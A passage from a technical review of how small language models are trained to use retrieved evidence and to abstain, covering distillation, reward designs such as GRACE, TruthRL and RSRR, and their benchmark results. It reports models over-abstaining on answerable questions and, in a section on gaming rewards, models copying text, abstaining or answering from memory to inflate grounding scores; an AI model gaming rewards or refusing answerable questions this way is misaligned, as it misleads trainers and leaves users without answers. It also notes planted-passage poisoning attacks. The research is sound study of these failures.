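| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

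The "kept the old answer" column covers only questions the model answered correctly from the original document. Xu and colleagues call keeping the old answer "evidence bypass." The last column shows the share of the model's statements that the source supports.

Distillation raised accuracy on the original documents by 3.4 points but lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3. The untrained model gave a correct answer and then kept it after the edit on about 10 of every 100 questions, compared with about 19 for the distilled model. The distilled model also abstained less often when the evidence was gone, and more of its reasoning lacked support. A user who saw only the accuracy on the original documents would think the model had improved.

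When the researchers rephrased the decisive passage without changing its meaning, distillation raised accuracy from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the originals. This suggests that the student wasn't just struggling with edited text in general.

Distillation increased bypass most on questions where the student already strongly preferred the original answer. Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favored that answer without seeing the document, and divided the questions into four groups by this measure. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest. The preference may not come from memory of the paper itself, because a model can also guess the usual answer, such as English when the question asks for the language of a dataset.

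The row for reasoning traces is relevant to the fine-tuning methods for cited reasoning because Xu and colleagues kept a teacher's trace if its final answer was correct, which is also one of the main conditions in OCC-RAG's filter. In their test, training on these traces raised bypass by 9.5 points, yet OCC-RAG has a lower memorization ratio than Qwen3 chat models of the same size. This may be because many of OCC-RAG's questions ask about obscure details on Wikipedia, and a small model can only answer them by reading if it doesn't already know the answers.

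### Two remedies

The first remedy is to show the teacher where the evidence is. During training, Xu and colleagues gave the teacher the exact text that determines the answer, while the student saw only the question and the document. In a weaker version, they gave the teacher only the numbers of the relevant paragraphs.

The second remedy, Evidence-Paired distillation, trains on two documents for each question, $D_0$ and $D_1$, which support different answers, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The student writes a response for each document and the teacher scores both. An extra loss then compares the two possible answers under each document:

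$$\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \max\left(0,\; m - s(a_b \mid D_b) + s(a_{1-b} \mid D_b)\right)$$

The score $s$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the margin $m$ is 0.2. If the new answer scores −1.0 and the old one −0.9 with the edited document, the loss for that document is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.3. It reaches zero once the new answer leads by 0.2. A model that ignores the documents gives each answer the same score with either document, so a lead that reduces the loss for one document increases it for the other, and the total loss can never fall below 0.4.

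| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, edited document | Kept the old answer | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Teacher sees paragraph numbers | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 68.2% |
| Teacher sees the decisive text | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |
| Edited documents, no extra loss | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 62.3% |
| Evidence-Paired distillation | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |
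| Short answers for both documents, no teacher | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 63.8% |

Showing the teacher the text that determines the answer worked best by a wide margin. It recovered the whole loss on edited documents and left the student 8.1 points better than before training. This suggests that much of the problem comes from teachers that miss the evidence in a long paper and pass on guesses.

The drawback is that someone has to mark the evidence. This takes a lot of work for an organization's existing questions, but almost none when a large model writes the questions from chosen paragraphs, as in OCC-RAG, because the trainer already knows which paragraph holds the answer.

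Evidence-Paired distillation recovered 66% of the loss on edited documents and kept 85% of the gain on the originals. Correct abstention rose from 14.4% to 19.1%. In three further tests, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student or with questions from peer reviews, the method recovered 54–62% of the loss. In the main test, the student still did worse than the untrained model on every measure except accuracy on the original and paraphrased documents.

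Adding edited documents without the extra loss made the student keep the old answer less often, but the student got the new answer right more often only with the extra loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the short answers to both documents did nearly as well without a teacher, though accuracy on the originals was 1.4 points lower. For a team with a small budget, ordinary fine-tuning is probably the better place to start.

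Both documents in each pair support an answer, so the pairs don't teach the model when to abstain. Even the untrained model abstained on only 22.0% of the questions with deleted evidence. Adding a third version of each document, with the decisive fact removed and abstention as the target, could teach the model when to abstain.

### Checking the answer without training

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model is relying on memory each time it answers. A program makes three copies of the question and passages, replacing the real names with different invented ones in each, and the model answers the original and all three copies. The program then changes the invented names in the answers back to the real ones. If the model is using the text, its answers should change with the names and match the original answer once converted. If fewer than two of the three match,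 the system abstains. One question asked which position Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage only said that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model first answered "winger" but gave the same answer for only one of the three copies, so the system abstained. On 200 unanswerable questions, it abstained 71% of the time, compared with 9% and 11% for two other checks. The researchers chose questions on which those two checks favored answering, so the comparison is lopsided. The method also requires four answers per question and works best when the question and evidence are about named people, places or organizations. Nguyen and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 24 billion parameters. With a small model, the invented names might cause errors that make the system abstain too often.

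### Whether to follow or doubt a false passage

ConFiQA counts an answer as correct if it follows an altered passage, while Setiawan's test of untrained small models counts that answer as an error and accepts only abstention. Even the true answer is an error in Setiawan's test, because the test is meant to measure whether a model notices unreliable evidence. A model that improves on one test can therefore get worse on the other.

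The best argument for following the passage is that the model's memory may be out of date. Following the passage also makes mistakes easier to trace, since a reader can open the source and find the false sentence, which isn't possible when the answer comes from memory. Small models are also poor at distinguishing true claims from false ones, because they store relatively few facts.

Most people who ask a question want to know what is true, but documents can contain errors or deliberate lies. Setiawan cites an attack in which five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Training a model to follow its context more closely would probably make it more vulnerable to such attacks. Jeripity Venkata points out that the same readiness to follow a document makes models both easy to correct and easy to mislead. Xu and colleagues also warn against treating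 success on edited documents as a general sign of trustworthiness.

A model can't satisfy both tests by reading more carefully, because both alter their passages in the same way. Nothing in the text marks the *Gully Boy* passage as one to follow and the passage about Anne Archer's song as one to doubt. To tell the two situations apart, a model would need information from outside the passage:

- **An instruction about which source has authority.** Models respond strongly to this. Setiawan's prompts told the models to answer using only the provided context, so a model that abstained because of its memory would arguably have been disobeying.
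- **The passage's date and origin.** A recent official document is good evidence that a head of state has changed. It is much weaker evidence that a different person recorded an old song.
- **Independent evidence.** Setiawan suggests comparing several passages or running a second search. The model's own memory is a poor substitute, since it can contain the same error as the passage.

ConFiQA's scoring better suits a model that is supposed to answer only from supplied documents, but the model should abstain on some altered passages. If an edit to the Bauer passage replaces "Counter Terrorist Unit" with another unit, the context is still sufficient and the new unit is the faithful answer. If the edit replaces *24* with another series, the context no longer connects Hayes with Bauer, and the model should abstain. Anyone who makes training data by swapping names has to check whether the context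 is still sufficient after each edit before assigning the label.

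## Rewards for using evidence and judging its sufficiency

In reinforcement learning, only the reward determines which of a model's replies become more likely. If the reward doesn't cover a skill, such as judging when to abstain, the model can get worse at it during training.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers usually give search agents, which look up their own evidence, a training reward of 1 if the final answer matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. An abstention earns 0, just like a wrong answer.

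Suppose a model gets the Karen Hayes question without the Bauer passage and writes eight rollouts. Four abstain, three name a wrong unit, and one correctly guesses "Counter Terrorist Unit". The lucky guess has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven rollouts, including the four abstentions, each have an advantage of −0.38. If no guess is right, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention therefore never has a positive advantage, and every lucky guess makes abstaining less likely.

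This effect appears in models trained with ARENA, a method that rewards format, accuracy and relevance but not abstention. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) presents the method under its newer name, TRACE. When Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, correct abstentions fell from 42.2% to 20.7% on QASPER and from 60.8% to 38.7% on HotpotQA. ARENA's developers released an 8-billion-parameter model that abstained on none of the 204 HotpotQA questions that lacked sufficient evidence, even though the prompt included an example of an abstention.

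### A reward in three stages

GRACE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, adds up the reward in stages:

1. **Format (0.5 points).** The reply must contain either a block that quotes the decisive sentences or a block that declares the evidence insufficient, followed by an answer block.
2. **Sufficiency (1 point).** The model must have chosen the right kind of block for the context.
3. **Content.** If the evidence is sufficient, the quotes and the answer each earn points for overlapping with the recorded ones.

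A reply that fails one stage receives no reward from the later ones. When the Bauer passage is missing, a reply that quotes other evidence and guesses "Counter Terrorist Unit" receives 0.5, while a correct abstention receives 1.5. Some other methods give a fixed reward for any abstention, but GRACE gives the extra point only when abstention is the labeled answer.

The overlap score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Precision $P$ is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the model's text, and recall $R$ is its length divided by the number of words in the recorded text. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

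Suppose the marked evidence for the Hayes question is "Karen Hayes is a character in the series 24" (9 words) and "Jack Bauer is the lead of 24 and a member of the Counter Terrorist Unit" (15 words). If the model quotes only the second sentence, its precision is 1, its recall is 15/24, and its score is 0.77. The wrong answer "Special Victims Unit" shares one word of three with the right answer and scores 0.33. GRACE weights quotes and answers differently, but this example gives both a weight of 1.

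| Rollout, with both passages present | Format | Sufficiency | Quotes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, "Counter Terrorist Unit" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 0.82 |
| Bauer sentence only, "Counter Terrorist Unit" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 3.27 | 0.62 |
| Both sentences, "Special Victims Unit" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.83 | 0.26 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.70 |

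The wrong answer has a positive advantage because the abstention lowers the average reward so much. The model therefore mainly learns to judge sufficiency at first, and differences in content matter more once it does so correctly in most rollouts.

A correct answer can earn 3.5 points here and a correct abstention only 1.5. This gap favors answering less than one might expect, because training compares rollouts only with others for the same question and context, where either answering or abstaining is right, but not both.

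Zhao and colleagues train with a version of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% before clipping but fall by only 20%, so rare replies have more room to become common. DAPO normally skips questions on which all rollouts earn the same reward. Zhao and colleagues dropped this step because their overlap scores take many values, so ties should be rare. But when the evidence is insufficient, a well-formatted reply can earn only 0.5 or 1.5, so ties are likely and the model may learn nothing from many of these questions.

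GRACE's block for insufficient evidence is also looser than a strict abstention, because the prompt tells the model to use that block to recall what it knows about the question and then answer. This answer does not affect the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages answering from memory. In one published example, the trained Qwen3-4B stated that the evidence was missing, then answered correctly from memory. The user then gets an unsupported answer with a warning, which Zhao and colleagues count as a correct abstention. The reward is also the same whether or not the block names the missing fact. For strict abstention, a trainer could require a fixed phrase in the answer block.

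### What GRACE achieved

Each training run used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA or 2,593 from QASPER and took about 32 GPU-hours. In the main test, the models received three passages from a search program. Zhao and colleagues treated the evidence as insufficient if the search had missed the marked passages. The table shows how often a language model judged the replies correct.

| Model and training | QASPER, answers | QASPER, abstentions | HotpotQA, answers | HotpotQA, abstentions |
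|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on template replies | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuned on template replies | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
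| GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, training with GRACE increased Qwen3-4B's correct abstentions by 82 out of 251 but reduced its correct answers by 55 out of 1,200. On HotpotQA, correct abstentions rose much less, by 11 out of 204, and correct answers rose by 6 out of 296. The smaller gain in abstentions may be because a failed search can still return one of the two passages a HotpotQA question needs, and GRACE's training contexts rarely include such cases.

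GRACE halved Llama's correct abstentions on HotpotQA, from 89.2% to 44.6%. The prompted model answered only 27.4% of the answerable questions correctly, presumably because it abstained on most of them, so making it useful required some decline. Balanced accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.7%. But fine-tuning on template replies reached 69.0% without reinforcement learning, and also did slightly better than GRACE with the two other search programs in the study. GRACE's clear advantage for Llama was on QASPER.

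The training also seems to carry over poorly to new material. A Qwen3-4B model trained on QASPER answered 90.9% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly and abstained on 59.3% of the unanswerable ones, almost the same as the prompted model. Zhao and colleagues say that it still outperforms the untrained model, but in this test the difference was one question out of 500. The training did not reduce general knowledge, since scores on a set of exam questions stayed level or rose slightly.

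Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding quotes and answers only for exact matches. The share of correct answers stayed about the same, at 92.6%, but the overlap between the model's quotes and the marked evidence fell from 70.4 to 21.8 out of 100. A model rarely reproduces long sentences exactly, and near misses earned no reward. The result also means that a high share of correct answers is poor evidence that a model has found the right support for them.

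Giving quotes and answers equal weight reduced correct abstentions from 66.2% to 56.4%. This is surprising because abstentions earn no content points, but each version was run only once, so the drop could partly be chance. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the reward without its stages, so it's unclear how much the stages contribute.

### Trust-Align and over-abstention

Trust-Align is an earlier method that pursues similar goals with preference training. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built 19,000 pairs of replies that cover five errors:

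- incorrect or incomplete answers;
- answers without sufficient evidence;
- abstentions despite sufficient evidence;
- redundant citations;
- citations that don't support their statement.

The questions come from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, where a good answer often contains several facts. Song and colleagues combined them with relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 contexts. GPT-4 assembled the preferred answers from recorded facts and citations. If the documents supported none of the facts, the preferred reply was a fixed apology for not finding an answer. The rejected replies came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which made at least one of the five errors in about 41,000 contexts. Song and colleagues ranked these replies by the severity of their errors and selected the pairs from the worst half. The model therefore trains on a small model's actual mistakes, including both kinds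 of abstention error.

Song and colleagues introduced Trust-Score to compare models. It averages a model's scores for correct answers, decisions about when to abstain, and citations. Trust-Align beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset.

In the test by Zhao and colleagues, however, Qwen3-4B trained with Trust-Align abstained on 96.6% of the HotpotQA questions without sufficient evidence but correctly answered only 11.5% of those with sufficient evidence. HotpotQA was unfamiliar to this model, but *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem on Trust-Align's own datasets. Its Llama 3.1 8B model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align's data and then with DPO on its preference pairs.

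| Dataset | Questions with sufficient evidence | Answered after fine-tuning | Answered after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 72.2% | 33.7% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 33.7% | 28.1% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 21.1% | 4.6% |

DPO made a model abstain far too often on ASQA and ELI5, although it had answered about as often as it should before. A likely reason is that the preferred abstention is always the same sentence, while the preferred answers all differ, so training can easily lower the loss by making that sentence more likely regardless of the question. The effect depends on the model, since Qwen3-4B still answered 65.6% of the ASQA questions after DPO.

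A model's Trust-Score can rise even when it answers fewer questions. On ELI5, Llama's score rose from 44.1 to 47.9 while the share of questions it answered fell to 4.6%, because the few answers it still gave had better citations.

### Reasoning that says more than any passage

Rajapakse and de Rijke reward the model's reasoning without needing marked evidence sentences. Their method is called RSRR, for Reward Shaping for Refusal and Reasoning. A ranking model with 7 billion parameters scores how relevant a text is to the question, and the relevance reward is the score of the model's reasoning minus that of the best single passage:

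$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d} \text{Rel}(q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning and $d$ is one of the passages. If the Hayes passage scores 3, the Bauer passage scores 4, and reasoning that connects Hayes with Bauer's unit scores 6, the reward is 2. Reasoning that only repeats the Bauer passage would get a reward of about 0, so the model has to combine passages to get a higher one.

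A correctness reward adds points for a right reply, which can be an answer or an abstention, and subtracts the same number for a wrong one. This number rises from 3 to 7 between training steps 100 and 800. Starting low lets the model try different ways of reasoning before the penalty for mistakes grows. At 7, a right reply earns 14 points more than a wrong one, so relevance probably matters mainly when comparing replies that are both right or both wrong. Training also uses smaller rewards for format and fluency, and a KL penalty.

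Rajapakse and de Rijke trained Llama 3.2 3B on BeerQA and tested it on the same four datasets as the prompted models. They also trained a version without the relevance reward. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Measure | Untrained | Without relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, evidence removed | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, evidence present | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
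| Correct answers, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Over-abstention, evidence present | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Over-abstention, distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

With distractors, RSRR gave about 34% more correct answers than the untrained model. (The paper's abstract reports a 39.8% gain, which doesn't match its table.) Correct answers and over-abstention both rose, so RSRR must have turned many wrong answers into correct ones or abstentions.

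The over-abstention figures are hard to interpret. On StrategyQA with distractors, RSRR's reported rates are 34.5% for correct answers and 85.6% for wrong abstentions, which can't both be shares of the same questions. The second figure may be a share of the errors. If so, over-abstention with the evidence present rose from about 6% of questions to 15%, still a large increase.

Most of the increase came from StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions often depend on facts that the passages don't state. Abstaining is correct by the context-only standard when an answer requires such a fact, so the scoring probably overstates how often RSRR over-abstains. Over-abstention also rose from 10.8% to 31.6% on PubMedQA, but only from 7.5% to 8.8% on BeerQA. The model therefore judged sufficiency best on BeerQA, which has the kind of question it was trained on.

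Balanced accuracy rose from 53% to about 72% with or without the relevance reward, so most of the improvement came from the other rewards. The relevance reward mainly made the model abstain less often. It helped more when distractors accompanied the evidence, raising correct answers by 9.4 points.

### Answers first, abstention second

Sim and colleagues split the training into two stages. They argue that the reward signal becomes noisy when a model has to learn to find answers, cite them and judge whether the evidence is sufficient all at once. The first stage of their method, Ground-GRPO, therefore uses 300 questions that all have sufficient evidence. A statement that contains a recorded answer scores 0.5 points. It gains another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if not, so a correct answer with a bad citation scores zero. Following the required format adds up to 2 more points.

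The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which lack sufficient evidence. On these, the model earns up to 1 point for an abstention close to the standard wording. On the rest, it earns 0.5 points for not abstaining, plus the rewards from the first stage.

The next table shows results on ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training. The models reasoned before answering, and the Llama model was a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The score of a model that answered every question implies that about 31% of the questions had sufficient evidence.

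| Model | Measure | Prompted | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Questions answered | 82.5% | 94.3% | 85.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trust-Score | 40.7 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Questions answered | 82.6% | 99.4% | 80.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trust-Score | 42.2 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions answered | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 45.5% |
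| Llama 3.1 8B | Trust-Score | 27.7 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 47.1 |

Training on the second stage alone hardly changed how often the models abstained, although that stage contained all the examples of abstention. The second stage worked much better after the first. This may be because a reply in the wrong format earns no reward for its answer or abstention, so a model that already knows the format gets more useful feedback. Even so, all three models answered far more than 31% of the questions. On ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, using both stages raised Trust-Score by an average of 6.8% over the second stage alone.

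Without reasoning, the effects of the same training varied widely by model. On ExpertQA, the share of questions Qwen3-8B answered fell from 98.6% to 29.1%, close to the ideal share, and its Trust-Score rose from 39.1 to 60.9. Qwen3-4B still answered 98.3% of the questions after training, and its Trust-Score fell from 38.1 to 35.2. Llama's share rose from 90.4% to 100%, and its Trust-Score fell from 39.6 to 30.2.

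The order of the stages may be partly responsible. A model learns to abstain only if some of its eight rollouts abstain, and the first stage rewards only answers. If the first stage eliminates abstentions, the second stage has none to reward. Sim and colleagues recommend reasoning models because their Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 7.0 for non-reasoning models, but the best Qwen3-8B result on ExpertQA came without reasoning.

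Supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align's data before reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model has already seen abstentions. After both stages, Qwen3-4B without reasoning answered 27.4% of the ExpertQA questions and reached a Trust-Score of 49.0, compared with 42.4 after fine-tuning alone. On QAMPARI, however, where answers are lists, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by an average of 9.7%. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward led models to list only the one or two answers they were most confident in.

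When they removed the penalty for bad citations from the reward, both Qwen models answered nearly every question. On QAMPARI, Qwen3-8B's score for deciding when to abstain fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the same as for a model that never abstains. Although the penalty applies only to answerable questions, it apparently kept the model from answering everything by lowering the average reward for answering.

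None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning agrees with the reply. In one case, the model concluded from the documents in its reasoning that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football, with 805, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Sim and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision, as judged by a separate model. Agreement improved by an average of 8%, but Trust-Score fell by 1.2%.

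### How a model can game these rewards

A reward for using evidence can encourage behavior the trainer didn't intend. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that a checking model found supported by the passages. Copied sentences nearly always pass this check. Before training, sentences in the model's own words failed it 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so copying was the easiest way to increase the reward.

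| Training | Copied text | Words per answer | Abstentions | Contains the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty stopped the model from copying more but led it to abstain more often, although the reward had no term for abstention. When the model apologizes instead of answering, it makes no claims the checker is likely to reject. The abstention rate could therefore rise without the model getting better at judging evidence.

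Pham and colleagues instead score each sentence separately. A sentence earns points only if the model wrote it in its own words, the passages support it, and it adds information that isn't in the question. With this reward, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's own sentences that lacked support fell from 24.9% to 16.1% on average across five datasets. But abstentions earn nothing, so the trained models abstained less than before, even on questions the passages didn't answer.

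GRACE's overlap score rewards the model for copying only the decisive sentences. A 500-word quote that includes the 24 marked words scores only 0.09 because its precision is low. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) also discourages copying everything, by rewarding overlap between the reasoning and the key evidence and subtracting points for overlap with distractors.

Word overlap is a poor test of meaning, though. If the model inserts "not" before "the lead of 24", the quotes still score 0.98. GRACE also scores the quotes and the answer separately, so the reply "Special Victims Unit" gets full marks for its quotes even though they contradict that answer. A model could take its answer from memory and then look for a matching quote.

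When a trainer adds several rewards together, training can improve the easiest one while the others get worse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave correctness and citations equal weight. On ELI5, Qwen3-4B's citation score rose from 39.0 to 44.6, while its correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, citations rose from 38.9 to 71.7 and correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, giving more to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, Qwen3-4B reached 59.5 for citations and 23.5 for correctness.

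The weak point of RSRR is its ranking model, which scores the reasoning against the question but not against the passages. Without the Bauer passage, an invented account of the main character of *24* and his unit might score higher than a statement that this information is missing. The correctness reward discourages such invention, but the relevance reward may still encourage it. That would fit with RSRR abstaining correctly less often than the version without the relevance reward, 90.3% against 94.6%. Rajapakse and de Rijke acknowledge that misjudged relevance could lead to undesired behavior.

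*Proof-of-Use* (2025) tests more directly whether the model uses the evidence. During training, the method corrupts a passage the model has cited and rewards the model for becoming less confident that the passage is helpful. But a model could learn to recognize corrupted text and lower its confidence without using the original passage for its answer. A reward based on document pairs like those in Evidence-Paired distillation would probably be harder to game.

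## How much reward an abstention should earn

If a trainer has removed the Bauer passage, the trainer knows that the model should abstain and can reward abstaining directly, as Zhao and colleagues do in GRACE. Often nobody knows the right decision in advance. The passages may be unchecked search results, or there may be no passages, so the model has to rely on its memory. The trainer can then only check the answer afterwards, and the reward should make abstaining a better choice than a poor guess but a worse one than an answer that is probably right. Most research on setting this reward uses questions without documents.

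### The threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

This is more than an abstention earns only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.8 when $\lambda = 4$. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering gains it 0.2 points on average when $\lambda = 1$ (0.6 − 0.4) but loses it 1 point on average when $\lambda = 4$ (0.6 − 1.6), so it should abstain in the second case.

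If an abstention earns $r_a$, a correct answer $r_c$ and a wrong one $r_w$, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above the abstention reward, $r_a$. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to stop a model partway through a mathematical solution that is likely to fail. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the threshold is $(1 + r_a)/2$, so an abstention reward of 0.5 sets it at 75%. Rewards of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −3 for wrong answers set the same threshold.

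*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model following the rule perfectly would have an accuracy at or above the threshold on the questions it answers. This requires the model to estimate its chance of being right accurately, and real models' estimates are only rough.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known reward of this kind, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) notes, this fixes the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being correct for every question.

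TruthRL uses GRPO, so abstentions become more likely when the other rollouts are wrong and less likely when those rollouts are correct. With a simpler reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, abstentions quickly disappeared in training.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each. They tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

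| Model and training | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward of 1 or −1 | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Reward of 1 or −1 | Yes | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
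| TruthRL | Yes | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

With documents, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by 35 points and raised its correct ones by almost 7. Compared with the reward of 1 or −1, it led to 29 points fewer wrong answers but also 8 points fewer correct ones. TruthRL also reduced wrong answers in smaller models. On CRAG, Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers fell from 45.1% to 21.5% with no loss of correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 45.4% to 16.2%, but its correct answers also fell by 7 points.

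A judge model compared each answer only with the recorded one, so a correct but unsupported answer earned the full point even in the runs with documents.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
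| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But this measure, like the reward of 0, gives no credit for abstaining. If an abstention is worth half as much as a correct answer, a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and a reward of 0 scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people using the system, which experiments can't determine.

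In practice, the formula's probability of being right is the probability that the grader accepts the answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions. The checker probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward than it should have.

Another version gave the model a full point for abstaining on questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the average difference between correct and wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model learned during training. A label based on removed evidence doesn't have this problem, because the passage is still missing however much the model improves.

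### One price, two models

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four rewards for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The questions came without documents, and each had "I don't know" added to its four options. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
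|---|---|---|---|
| No training or "I don't know" option | – | 46.8% / 53.2% / – | 67.5% / 32.5% / – |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 100.0% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 even a model that knows nothing has no reason to abstain. Granite's overall accuracy is just below 50%. If it couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones, its best policy would be to abstain from everything once the reward reached 0. It did slightly better than that by still answering 21% of the questions, with 15% of all questions answered correctly and 6% incorrectly. Qwen's accuracy was above 65% at the start, so it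 still had good reason to answer when the reward was 0.3.

With an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Granite abstained on every question, although it must have had a good chance of answering some correctly. *KARL* (2026) and *Abstention as an Action* (2026) attribute this problem, called abstention collapse, to the training process as well as the reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be chance.

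The method did not teach Granite to abstain on open mathematics questions, again posed without documents. Before training, even when the prompt allowed abstention, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions, or about once in 3,300 replies. With eight rollouts per question, an abstention would appear for only about one question in 400, so the abstention reward could rarely affect training. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite never abstained, though its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

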